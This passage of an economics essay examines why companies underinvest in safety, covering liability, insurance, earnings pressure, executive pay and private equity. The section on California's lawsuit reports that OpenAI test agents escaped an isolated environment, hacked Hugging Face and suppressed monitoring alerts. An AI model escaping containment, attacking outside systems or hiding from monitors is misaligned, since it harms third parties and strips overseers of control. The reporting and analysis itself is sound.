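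That is a big difference, and it could make the company buy precautions it would otherwise refuse. But the $1 billion measure that halves the risk would save them only $550 million, so they would still turn it down.

The objection is much stronger when the danger is high. Few people would accept a 50% chance of death to make their company richer, but some might accept a 1% chance for a fortune or a place in history. An executive who thinks a rival will create the danger anyway also has less to gain by holding back, although the shared danger could give rivals a reason to stop together.

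Investors seem to give extinction little thought. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* collected their views in September 2026, after people inside the AI company Anthropic had warned that AI could destroy humanity. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the ratings firm S&P, said no when asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said the focus was on revenue. The warnings might even help AI companies, since governments and businesses would have to buy AI to defend themselves against it.

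Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at Siebert, told Axios that he worried far less about the end of humanity than about operational or security failures. His example was CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a good part of its market value after releasing a faulty software update. Shareholders would lose money in a failure of that size, but they would survive it. They can also limit such losses by investing in other companies as well, which would not protect them against extinction.

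These are only a few people's comments, and some of them may think that extinction is very unlikely. But the comments suggest that a company's share price is a poor guide to how much danger the company poses. Paul Kedrosky, another investor, said that some shareholders fear talk of doom will lead the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute their own.

### Attempts to make AI companies pay

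In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents got out and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta also accused the company of ignoring or missing earlier signs that its agents were escaping.

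OpenAI had already called the attack a "warning shot" and promised better safeguards. It responded to the lawsuit by saying that the state seemed to be singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

Bonta claims that OpenAI broke California's unfair competition law by misleading people about safety. His other claim is that the company's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The nuisance claim is more relevant to catastrophes because it rests partly on harm that has not happened yet, so the state can bring it before one occurs.

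The penalties may matter less than the court orders. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports a requested penalty of $2,500 per defendant per violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000, though the court could count violations differently and reach a much larger number.

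California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. In Roe's terms, this would reduce g, the company's gain from a risky act, instead of adding to c, its later cost. A court would not need to value the harm to outsiders, but would need to work out how much OpenAI had earned by testing unsafely. An order to change the testing could work even if the company had earned nothing from it. No court has yet ruled on any of this.

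The named defendants are the company OpenAI Group PBC and the nonprofit that controls it, the OpenAI Foundation. Shavell discussed making other parties liable when they can control the company that causes the harm and have assets of their own. The foundation has that control, but much of its wealth is its stake in OpenAI, and a large enough disaster would wipe out that stake.

Members of Congress have proposed broader rules. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that the news outlet Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers for defective products, in some cases without proving carelessness. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product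 Liability Standards For AI Systems*, a business that deploys another company's AI could ask a court to dismiss the claims against it if the developer is available and solvent. If the developer has gone bankrupt, the business may have to stay in the case, which could give victims someone else to collect from.

Rules like these could make a company take ordinary accidents more seriously. They would do less about a very large disaster, because even if a court ordered the $10 billion company to pay the full $1 trillion, the victims would get at most $10 billion from it.

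### What insurance could do

Insurance could close some of that gap if the law required companies to buy it. Before the insurer's costs and profit, full cover for a 1% chance of $1 trillion in harm would cost $10 billion. The company would not buy this voluntarily, because 99% of the premium would pay for losses it could otherwise leave to other people.

If the company had to buy the policy, it would go ahead with the project only if it expected to gain more than the $10 billion that the project costs society on average. It would also want the $1 billion safety measure, which would halve the risk and so cut its premium by $5 billion. A premium can also influence short-term managers, because they have to pay it this year even if the accident would happen after they leave.

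All this depends on the insurer being able to see how careful the company is. If it can't, compulsory insurance can make the company less careful. Shavell thought that an insurer could easily check whether a nuclear plant had installed a safety device, but might not know how well the plant trained its operators. In another example, a utility worth $200 million has to buy a $1 billion policy. If better training would not lower the premium, the utility might skip training that it might have paid for without insurance, when its own $200 million was at stake.

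An insurer could probably check whether an AI company's test computers can reach the internet. It would be harder to tell whether staff respond to warnings, or whether an AI system behaves differently when nobody is watching. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI said that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. An insurer that relied on those alerts could charge a low premium for a dangerous system.

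Governments could instead require companies to hold a minimum level of assets. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) points out that this can keep out companies that ought to be allowed to operate. Shavell's earlier article gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars of harm but whose expected harm is only $100,000. A company might be willing and able to cover that expected cost without having millions in assets. In AI, a requirement of $1 trillion would exclude all but a handful of the world's largest companies.

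An insurer can also be judgment-proof. If it could not pay all of a $1 trillion claim, it has little reason to charge for the part it could not pay. A government could promise to cover the rest, but taxpayers would then bear that risk, and the company would have no added reason to be careful unless the government charged for the promise.

The price of insurance against extinction would be meaningless, because an insurer could offer unlimited cover for almost nothing, knowing that nobody would ever make a claim. Safety rules and criminal penalties for reckless testing could still work, because governments can enforce them before a disaster. But governments would need to know which precautions to demand. Shavell adds that a company can follow every safety rule and still run a project that is too dangerous to be worth doing.

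## Share prices, executive pay and the pull of the next quarter

Executives who will leave before a danger appears have even less reason to prevent it if their pay rises with the share price in the meantime. Critics usually blame this short-term thinking on the stock market, which reacts to each quarter's profits.

However, impatient shareholders do not automatically make companies impatient. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* points out that traders can gain from an investment without waiting for it to pay off. If a company announces a plant that will pay off in ten years, and investors think it is worth more than it costs, the share price rises that day, and someone who sells a week later still benefits. Shareholders' short horizons do damage only if something prevents today's share price from reflecting long-term value.

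### Waste that fools nobody

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, argued that the obstacle is a lack of information. A company's earnings in any year are part lasting and part luck, and nobody, including the managers, can tell the two apart. So when earnings rise, investors treat a fraction of the rise, α, as lasting. If α is 0.5, an extra $1 of earnings this year leads investors to expect an extra 50 cents in every later year, which is worth $5 today at a discount rate of 10%.

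This gives managers a reason to raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's by giving up investments that would pay off later, such as extra attention to clients or low prices that win lasting customers. They cut the least valuable investments first, so each extra dollar of earnings this year costs the company more next year than the one before. At a 10% discount rate, the first dollar costs $1.10 next year, so the company breaks even on it but loses money on every dollar after that.

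The managers own shares, and they expect to sell a fraction π of them at the current price and keep the rest. Stein lets π stand for several kinds of pressure, including the chance of a takeover and the need to raise money by issuing new shares. The managers go on borrowing until the cost of the last dollar, c′(b), reaches:

c′(b) = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

If π is zero, they stop when getting another $1 now would mean giving up $1.10 next year. If they expect to sell just 5% of their shares and α is 0.5, they continue until that figure reaches $1.45, which is in effect a hurdle rate of 45%.

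Investors understand this and allow for it. If they expect a company to inflate its earnings by $5 million a year, they subtract $5 million from whatever it reports. If the manager stops inflating, investors still subtract the $5 million. They then believe the company is doing $5 million worse than it is, and with the numbers above, its market value falls by $25 million. The manager therefore keeps inflating, and the company wastes money every year to avoid looking worse than it is. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would do better if managers stopped inflating and investors stopped deducting, but once investors stopped, every manager would have a reason to start again.

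The economist Michael Jensen had argued that concern for the share price makes managers look after the long term, and pointed out that share prices usually rise when companies announce new investment. Stein replied that prices would rise in his model too. If managers accept only projects that return 45%, investors learn from an announcement that the managers have found an exceptionally good project, but not that they turned down others returning 20%.

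The model works only if investors cannot see what the managers have cut. They can see whether a company has built a factory, but it is much harder to tell whether a fall in operating costs came from efficiency or neglect. A lot of safety spending is hard to judge for this reason, because training, inspections and maintenance look like ordinary costs in a company's accounts. If Stein is right, managers under pressure would cut these early and leave the visible equipment alone.

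### What companies give up to meet a forecast

Managers say they do behave this way. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed 401 financial executives, and 78% admitted to sacrificing long-term value to smooth earnings. When asked what their company might do if it looked likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter, about 80% said it would cut discretionary spending, a category that included maintenance as well as research and advertising. About 55% said it would delay a new project even at a small sacrifice in value. Only 8% said it would alter its accounting assumptions, which would not have harmed the company's actual business.

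The share price and management's reputation mattered more than bonuses. Of the executives, 82% said meeting targets supported the share price and 77% said it helped management's reputation, while only 40% agreed that it helped employees earn bonuses. "I miss the target, I'm out of a job," one executive told Graham and colleagues. Another compared a missed target to a cockroach, because anyone who sees one assumes there are hundreds behind the walls. This is close to Stein's trap, because investors expect a healthy company to find the last few cents somehow, so a company that refuses to look for them seems to be in worse trouble than it is.

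The survey does not establish how much value companies lose, because executives were describing what they might do and the question about delaying projects mentioned only a small sacrifice. In a later article, *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006) said that companies chasing earnings targets destroy more value than the high-profile frauds of the time had, but a survey is weak evidence for that comparison.

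Comparing listed companies with private ones, whose shares have no daily price, is another way to measure the damage. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compares American companies of similar size in the same industries. The listed companies invested substantially less and responded less when investment opportunities improved. The difference was greatest in industries where share prices react most strongly to earnings news, as Stein's model predicts. According to Asker and Ljungqvist's *Public Companies Exhibit Investment Myopia*, the data on private companies covered about 300,000 company-years between 2001 and 2011.

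Other comparisons suggest the opposite. *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?* (Gilje and Taillard, 2016) examined tens of thousands of natural gas projects and found that private companies responded less to new opportunities than listed ones. When a project needed a lot of capital, private companies tended to sell it to a listed company. *Investment Differences between Public and Private Firms* (Feldman and colleagues, 2021) used US tax returns and found that listed companies invested more, especially in research. Companies also shifted their investment toward research after going public and away from it after going private.

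These results may differ because a listing both exposes managers to pressure over earnings and gives the company cheaper access to capital. Which effect is larger could vary with the industry and with what a researcher counts as investment. Wiersema and colleagues found a similar lack of consensus in the wider research on short-termism, partly because scholars measure it in many different ways.

Roe doubts that the stock market as a whole is short-sighted. He notes that the most valuable American companies include Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, which spend heavily on projects with distant payoffs, and that Amazon's shares were expensive for years while it earned little profit. In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, observes that people have been complaining about corporate short-termism since about 1980. If companies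 had underinvested for that long, he argues, their profits should have collapsed, but profits were close to record highs. Investors also kept paying high prices for young companies that had no profits.

Stein had already answered the point about young companies. The pressure to inflate depends on α, and investors can learn very little from a biotechnology start-up's current earnings about whether its drug will work. If α falls from 0.5 to 0.05 in the example above, managers stop borrowing when the last dollar costs $1.19 instead of $1.45. Stein quotes a joke among analysts of high-tech start-ups that they don't worry about current earnings until the earnings turn positive. A company could therefore become less patient once it is profitable. In the survey by Graham and colleagues, 72% of technology companies were willing to delay a valuable project to meet a target, compared with 53% of other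 companies.

Kaplan's evidence on profits is harder to rebut, and it makes it unlikely that short-termism is ruining American companies. But profits are a much weaker guide to whether companies endanger other people. DuPont's profits were higher because of its pollution, and an economy full of companies like it would easily pass Kaplan's test.

The economist Stephen Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, also separates the company's interest from everyone else's. He found that companies that barely met analysts' forecasts increased their research spending more slowly, and he built a model of the whole economy to estimate the effect. In the model, boards deliberately put managers under short-term pressure to stop them from spending shareholders' money on pet projects, which makes companies slightly more valuable. But research benefits other companies too, so cutting it slows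 annual economic growth by at most about a tenth of a percentage point. Over thirty years, a tenth of a point a year would leave the economy about 3% smaller. By Roe's test, much of this loss is an externality, since the shareholders gain.

### Injuries and emissions in companies that just meet forecasts

In early 2005, eBay reported quarterly earnings one cent per share below analysts' average forecast, and its share price fell by 22%. Caskey and Ozel give this example in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) and ask whether the fear of such a fall makes workplaces more dangerous. Nobody can observe that fear directly, so they looked at companies that met the forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share. Earlier research had shown that these companies are more likely than others to have done something unusual to reach the forecast.

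Caskey and Ozel matched company accounts with injury records that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration collected from individual workplaces between 2002 and 2011. The data covered 868 companies, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. At companies that just met earnings forecasts, about 1 worker in 24 suffered a recorded injury in a year, compared with 1 in 27 elsewhere. After adjusting for other differences, Caskey and Ozel estimated that the injury rate was roughly 12% higher.

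Their data suggest two causes. Injuries rose more where companies had cut discretionary spending, which includes safety training and supervision, and where each employee was producing more. To produce more, people work faster and skip precautions, or work longer and get tired.

The increase was smaller in three settings: heavily unionized industries, states where injuries add more to a company's insurance bill, and companies that depend on government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record. In all three, a union, insurer or government customer makes the company notice injuries sooner. This fits the idea that managers under pressure overlook later costs, but it fits an externality equally well, because the insurance bill also shifts the cost from the worker to the company. A separate result favors short-termism in the strict sense. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Cohn and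 Wardlaw (2016) found that companies lose value when their injury rates rise, so some managers may be hurting their own shareholders as well as their workers.

Pollution shows a similar pattern. Thomas, Yao and colleagues (2022), whose study UCLA Anderson Review summarizes, found that American companies released about 15% more toxic chemicals in years when they just met the forecast. A company can save money within a year by running its pollution controls less, because the electricity, materials and labor cost far more than the equipment's yearly depreciation. It can switch off a scrubber and leave it on the factory roof, where investors can still see it.

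Companies that comfortably beat the forecast did not pollute more, so high production is unlikely to explain the result. Thomas and colleagues also found the increase when they measured emissions relative to sales, which avoids the statistical problem with logarithms that affects Akey and Appel's estimates. The extra pollution went into the air, where it is harder to trace than waste in water or soil. Releases of lead and ozone, which the government monitors continuously, did not rise, so managers apparently cut costs where they thought nobody would notice the pollution.

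Companies with high environmental ratings increased their pollution more than others did when they needed a few extra cents of earnings per share. They polluted less in most years, and Thomas and colleagues suggest that this record gave them room to pollute more in a difficult one. An investor who relied on the ratings to find companies with a long view would have missed these increases.

A long-term owner does not always prevent companies from polluting more to meet forecasts either. A study of China by Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) found that companies owned by the central government released more sulfur dioxide when they narrowly met forecasts, while privately owned companies did not. This is probably because local inspectors have little power over centrally owned companies, which makes it easier for those companies to pollute without being punished.

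*Short-Termist Carbon Emissions* (Maeckle, 2024) compared companies that just met the forecast with those that just missed it. Carbon emissions grew about 4.7 percentage points faster in the companies that met it, and the gap persisted for up to two more years. Maeckle warns against treating this as the effect of short-term pressure. Better managers, for example, may be more likely to land just above a forecast, and they may also run their companies differently. The same warning applies to the studies of injuries and toxic chemicals, because chance did not decide which companies met the target in any of these studies.

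To get around this, Maeckle built a model similar to Terry's. It implies that removing short-term incentives from managers' contracts would cut a company's carbon emissions by 2.2% and its profits by 0.4%. Each ton of carbon dioxide avoided would cost shareholders about $84, while a leading estimate puts the damage from a ton at $178. As in Terry's model, short-term pressure benefits the owners and harms everyone else. This result depends partly on Maeckle's assumption that managers would otherwise spend more on cutting emissions than shareholders want. If managers are indifferent to the climate, the owners gain less from the pressure.

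Analysts may also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that companies followed by more analysts have fewer injuries, particularly where unions are weak, and that their managers are more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. A company that analysts watch closely may be safer in most years but still cut corners when it is about to miss their forecast by a cent.

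### Paying executives to wait

Companies pay chief executives largely in shares and stock options that they cannot sell until a set date, when the award vests. An executive with many shares about to vest resembles a manager with a high π in Stein's model. The board chose the vesting date years earlier, so the date is probably unrelated to how good the company's investment opportunities are at the time. Vesting dates therefore provide a better test than comparing companies that chose different strategies.

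*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2017) found that research and capital spending grew more slowly in quarters when more of the chief executive's shares and options were due to vest. Companies also issued more optimistic earnings guidance in those quarters. The slower growth in spending could mean that executives were cutting waste. *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (Edmans, Fang and Huang, 2022) tested a version of this explanation. It found that companies were also more likely to buy back shares or announce an acquisition when their chief executive's shares were vesting, and that returns over the following years were worse, which suggests that the executives were not acting in shareholders' long-term interest. Neither study measured safety, but an executive who postpones research to support the share price for one quarter could postpone maintenance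 for the same reason.

People who want longer horizons often cite *Measuring the Economic Impact of Short-Termism* (McKinsey Global Institute, 2017), which sorted 615 large and medium-sized American companies by signs of a long-term outlook, such as high investment and rarely beating forecasts by a cent or two. Between 2001 and 2014, revenue grew 47% more at the "long-term" companies than at the others. But success can produce the same signs, because a company with booming sales has more projects worth investing in and less need to find an extra cent to beat a forecast. The study may therefore have identified companies that were already doing well rather than companies that planned further ahead.

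Flammer and Bansal (2017) tried to remove this problem in *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?* Shareholders of American companies sometimes vote on proposals to tie executives' pay to long-term results. A company where 51% vote in favor is probably much like one where 49% do, so any later difference between them likely comes from the proposal passing. They found that companies where the proposal narrowly passed became more valuable and more profitable. These companies also invested more in innovation and in relations with employees, communities and the environment. That last result is the most encouraging for safety in the research on pay, although spending on these relations is only a rough proxy for preventing accidents.

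The method assumes that chance decides close votes, but *How Close Are Close Shareholder Votes?* (Bach and Metzger, 2019) gives a reason to doubt this. Across shareholder proposals in general, management wins far more of the close votes than it would by chance. Managers can follow the count as it comes in and lobby large shareholders before the vote closes. The companies where such a proposal narrowly passes may therefore be those with weaker managers, or with managers who did not mind losing. Even if the result is sound, it applies to companies whose shareholders were evenly divided, and may not apply to companies where nobody had asked for a change.

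Evidence from banking casts the most doubt on the idea that paying executives in shares lengthens their planning horizons. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied the chief executives of nearly a hundred American banks before the crash of 2008. On average, these executives held shares and options worth several times their yearly pay. Banks whose chiefs' interests were more closely aligned with shareholders' did no better in the crisis, and some evidence suggests they did worse. The chiefs did not sell off their holdings beforehand, and they lost about $30 million each on average.

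One explanation is that the executives did not see the crash coming, and no pay scheme makes people avoid a danger they do not believe in. Another is limited liability, which gives an executive who thinks like a shareholder a reason to take more risk at creditors' expense, even if the executive has to hold the shares for longer.

Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) argue in *The Wages of Failure* that the executives' losses on paper are misleading. Between 2000 and 2008, the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in cash bonuses and share sales, and those at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion. Both investment banks collapsed in 2008. The executives would have been richer if their banks had survived, but they had already made fortunes from the years of risk-taking. Their pay could therefore have rewarded a short horizon. The evidence does not show that pay caused the collapses,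 and it does not cover executives with similar pay at banks that survived.

Deferred pay is meant to close that gap by holding back part of an executive's earnings for several years. Suppose an executive is due a bonus of $5 million, and skipping maintenance would add $500,000 to it but also add a 20% chance of a serious accident within five years. If the company pays at once, the executive gains by skipping maintenance. If it holds the full $5.5 million for five years and cancels it after an accident, skipping maintenance brings an expected loss of $1.1 million for a gain of $500,000. The risk of an accident in year eight would still not affect the decision. No realistic deferral would have lasted long enough to penalize DuPont's executives, since the largest settlement came 33 years after their decision.

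A clawback lets a company demand money back after paying it, which is harder than withholding it because the executive may have spent it or may go to court. Wells Fargo's board recovered tens of millions of dollars from its former chief executive after employees opened accounts in customers' names without permission. Since 2023, American stock exchanges have required listed companies to claw back executives' bonuses that were calculated from incorrect accounts, whether or not the executive was at fault. An explosion or a chemical leak does not trigger this rule unless the accounts were also wrong. Britain went further for banks in 2015, requiring them to be able to reclaim bonuses for at least seven years after the award, including for serious failures of risk management.

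The form of a deferred award also matters. If the award is in shares, the executive loses money only if the share price falls when the harm becomes public, which was Roe's reservation about this remedy. If it is cash that the executive forfeits when the company fails, the executive has a creditor's interests and less of the owners' taste for risk. A company could instead tie the award directly to its safety record. That would cover harms that never affect the share price, but it would also give executives a reason to hide accidents.

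American investors may soon see less about these arrangements. On November 13, 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, proposed rules that would simplify what companies disclose about clawbacks. According to Goodwin's *SEC Releases Highly Anticipated Proposal To Reform Executive Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026), companies would have to report detailed pay only for the chief executive and the finance chief. Researchers who study vesting could still track those two, but not the other senior executives, some of whom run the plants.

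### Would fewer reports help?

If quarterly targets cause the trouble, a government could let companies report less often. The United States has required reports every quarter since 1970, after fifteen years of requiring them twice a year. President Trump called for an end to the requirement, and on May 5, 2026 the SEC proposed to make it optional. Under the plan that National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026) describes, a company could choose each year to file one half-year report in place of three quarterly ones. The SEC said that this could reduce short-termism, according to The Daily Upside's *SEC Is Revamping Earnings Season. Will Companies Really Ditch Quarterly Reports?*

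The SEC had not adopted the rule by late November. In *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman lists it among several pending changes and expects final rules in early 2027, but says a later administration could undo them. Public opposition has been strong, though counts of the comments differ. *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), from the campaign group Keep It Quarterly, counts more than 200,000, with 99% against the rule, while the Los Angeles Times' *Proposed Rules Could Decrease Reporting Requirements For Public Companies* (2026) reported more than 5,000. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), four Wharton School professors also object, arguing that the SEC overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

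The best evidence for less frequent reporting comes from the period when American companies moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports. Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2018), in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, found that companies cut their investment considerably after they began reporting more often. Companies made the move at different times between 1950 and 1970, which helps to separate its effect from changes in the wider economy.

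In Britain, by contrast, *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting*, by Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, found no clear effect on investment when quarterly updates became mandatory in 2007 or when the rule was dropped in 2014. By the end of 2015, fewer than one in ten companies had stopped publishing the updates. But Britain had required only a short description of how business was going, whereas American companies must publish full quarterly accounts, so dropping the American requirement could have a larger effect.

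The SEC's proposal could do more only if companies switch to semiannual reporting, and most large ones probably won't. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting* expects most large and medium-sized companies to keep reporting quarterly, because investors want the reports and many loan agreements require them. The Legal 500's *What Public Companies Need To Know* (2026) reports that speakers at an October conference thought large companies that switched might still publish quarterly figures in another form. The SEC estimates that companies would save more than $200 million a year in total, or about $43,000 for each of the roughly 4,700 companies listed on American exchanges, which is too little to persuade a large company to annoy its shareholders.

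Stein's model also gives a reason for caution about less frequent reporting. Managers would have fewer dates on which to inflate earnings, but investors would learn more from each report, and each might move the share price further. The forecasts in Thomas and colleagues' study of toxic emissions were for annual earnings, so a company that reported only twice a year would still have an annual forecast to meet, and could still switch off its scrubbers to meet it.

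## Safety records under owners who plan to sell and owners who plan to stay

Buyout funds, the main kind of private equity, are a standard example of short-term owners because they plan to sell each company they buy. Their investors do commit money for years at a time, and a listed company can avoid quarterly forecasts if a fund buys it and takes it off the stock exchange. Governments and many families have no plans to sell the companies they own. If a long horizon makes owners more careful, plants owned by governments and these families should have better safety records than plants owned by funds.

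### How a buyout fund makes money

Gupta, Howell and colleagues explain in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2021) that most private equity funds have ten years to return their investors' money, so they keep each company for three to seven years. A fund borrows most of the purchase price, and the company it buys owes the debt. The fund's managers earn most of their pay from a 20% share of the profit when they sell.

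Suppose a fund buys a company for $100 million, using $25 million from investors and $75 million of debt. The company pays the interest, and five years later the fund sells it for $130 million and repays the debt, leaving $55 million. The profit is $30 million, of which the fund's managers keep $6 million. If the company had become worthless instead, the investors would have lost $25 million and the lenders $75 million, while the managers would have received no profit but paid nothing. The debt lets the investors nearly double their money when the company does well, even after paying the managers, and gives them less to lose in a disaster. This is Shavell's judgment-proof problem again, in a company deliberately set up with little of its owners' money at stake.

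The exit date has a separate effect. Suppose the company saves $1 million a year by cutting maintenance, and the neglect will cost the next owner $2 million a year in breakdowns and accidents. Buyers often value a company at a multiple of its yearly earnings. If the next owner pays ten times earnings and does not notice the neglect, the fund gets an extra $10 million, or 40% of what its investors put in. If the next owner does notice, it will expect yearly earnings to be $1 million lower than before the cuts, and the fund loses $10 million. The fund can therefore profit from safety spending whose benefits come after it leaves, as long as buyers can see the difference.

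A fund can also take money out of a company before selling it. In 2007, the Carlyle Group bought the nursing home chain HCR ManorCare for about $6.3 billion, three-quarters of it debt. Four years later, Carlyle sold the chain's buildings for $6.1 billion, and ManorCare began paying rent on them. Gupta and colleagues cite a Washington Post investigation that found worse care after the sale. ManorCare could not keep up with its rent and interest and entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2018. Carlyle had by then owned the chain for eleven years, longer than many funds plan to stay, but it had long since raised nearly the whole purchase price by selling the buildings.

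A buyout changes the owner's planning horizon, the company's debt and the managers' rewards all at once, so a bad safety record afterward could come from any of these.

### Deaths in nursing homes

Gupta and colleagues studied about 12,400 for-profit American nursing homes, using data from 2000 to 2017. Funds bought 1,674 of the homes in 128 deals. The researchers looked at 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the government's health insurance for older people. These patients had usually come from a hospital, and about one in six died during the stay or within 90 days of it.

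A simple comparison probably understates the harm from nursing home buyouts. After a buyout, deaths rose by 0.3 percentage points relative to other for-profit homes in the same region and year, an increase of about 2%. Deaths should have fallen, because the homes were admitting healthier patients, with fewer who had dementia or depression and fewer who needed a lot of help with daily life.

To deal with this, the researchers relied on people's tendency to choose a nursing home nearby. Half the patients lived within 4.8 miles of theirs. For each patient, they took the distance to the nearest fund-owned home and subtracted the distance to the nearest home with another owner. A patient was 2.6 percentage points more likely to enter a fund-owned home when this difference was five miles smaller. Distance was almost unrelated to how ill patients were, so if people who lived closer to fund-owned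 homes died more often, the homes were probably responsible.

By this method, going to a fund-owned home raised the chance of death by about 2 percentage points, or 11%. Gupta and colleagues estimate that this amounts to 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years. Medicare's bill for each stay also rose by 8%.

Staffing explains part of the increase in deaths. Nursing assistants, who wash patients, help them move and provide most other daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient. The homes hired more registered nurses, who handle complex medical treatment. Deaths rose by about 14% among healthier patients and 8% among sicker ones, which is consistent with homes maintaining medical care but neglecting daily care. Patients also lost more mobility and reported more pain.

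Medicare and Medicaid (the program for people with low incomes) provide most of a nursing home's revenue, and during these years they paid a set amount per day whatever the quality. Earlier studies had found that patients hardly respond to the government's published ratings, so a home with bad care would lose fewer customers than it would in an ordinary market. An owner who plans to stay might still protect a home's reputation, but would have less to gain from doing so.

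The timing gives some reason to doubt that the planned sale was the main cause, since several measures of patients' well-being worsened soon after the buyout, years before the sale. An owner who plans to sell may want to cut costs early to collect the savings for longer, but a company that suddenly owes a lot of interest would also cut costs early. Interest payments more than tripled after buyouts, and the homes with the most debt accounted for the decline in quality.

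The estimate of 11% also depends on the distance method, since the simple comparison gives 2%. The 11% estimate applies most directly to patients who chose a home because it was close, although a further analysis produced a similar figure for the average patient. The funds also favored larger homes in cities, with lower ratings than most, and these might respond differently to being bought than other homes would.

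Gupta and colleagues also review research that is less damning. A study of five chains in Ohio, which also used distance, found little evidence of worse quality, though it did not examine deaths. Two studies of the COVID-19 pandemic found that fund-owned homes did as well as others or better. Another study found that fund-owned homes increased nursing hours where they faced strong competition and cut them where they did not, so the harm may depend on whether patients can choose another home.

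### Infections and falls in hospitals

A study of hospitals also found worse safety under private equity. Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023) compared about 660,000 Medicare hospital stays at 51 hospitals that private equity firms had acquired with 4.2 million stays at 259 similar hospitals. They counted conditions that patients develop in the hospital and that good care can often prevent. After an acquisition, these rose by 25.4% relative to the other hospitals. Most of the increase came from falls and from bloodstream infections linked to central lines, which are tubes placed in large veins.

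HealthDay (2023) reports that infections after surgery doubled at the acquired hospitals, from 10.8 to 21.6 per 10,000 stays, even though the hospitals performed 8.1% fewer operations. These infections became less common at the comparison hospitals.

Yet slightly fewer patients died in the acquired hospitals, and by 30 days after discharge there was no difference in deaths. According to Medical Economics' *What happens to patient care after private equity acquires a hospital*, Kannan and colleagues think the acquired hospitals were sending more patients to other facilities, where some of them died. They suspect that staffing cuts caused the falls and infections, because both depend heavily on how many nurses are on duty, but they had no direct evidence of cuts at these hospitals.

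With only 51 acquired hospitals, a few badly run ones could strongly affect the average. Investors may also have bought hospitals that were already likely to get worse, although the comparison with similar hospitals reduces this problem. As with nursing homes, the study looks at private equity ownership as a whole, so it cannot show how much of the harm came from planning to sell.

### Fewer injuries at work

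Planning to sell does not always make owners careless about safety. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found that workers were hurt less often after a buyout. They studied American listed companies that funds bought between 1997 and 2007, using the injury logs that employers must keep and supply to the government on request. They compared each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry, from four years before the buyout to four years after.

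Before the buyouts, companies recorded 6.7 injuries a year for every 100 workers. Afterwards, the rate fell by 0.7 to 1 injury relative to the comparison workplaces, or 11% to 15%. That meant three or four fewer injuries a year at an average workplace of 448 employees. The improvement began in the second year and lasted at least until the fourth. Injuries serious enough to keep someone away from their usual job also fell.

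Companies could have achieved this by hiding injuries. To check, Cohn and colleagues looked at surprise visits by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, whose inspectors reach their own conclusions. Before the buyouts, inspectors found a serious violation on about a third of visits. Afterwards, the chance of finding one fell by 22% to 29%.

The companies also cut jobs, but mostly at the workplaces that were already safest, so they had not simply got rid of dangerous work. A former executive of the store chain Garden Ridge Pottery said its administrative staff fell from 350 to 60 after its buyout in 2000. The stores also replaced pegboards with shelves that took less time to stock. Many executives described collecting more information about each workplace and monitoring it more closely. Changes like these can prevent injuries even when the aim is efficiency.

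Funds also seem to profit from the improvement. Companies whose injury rates fell more were more likely to return to the stock market, which is usually the most lucrative way for a fund to sell. Better management could have caused both, so the link does not prove that buyers paid for safety. But buyers can easily check an injury log covering several years, and a fund can profit from safety improvements only if buyers can see them.

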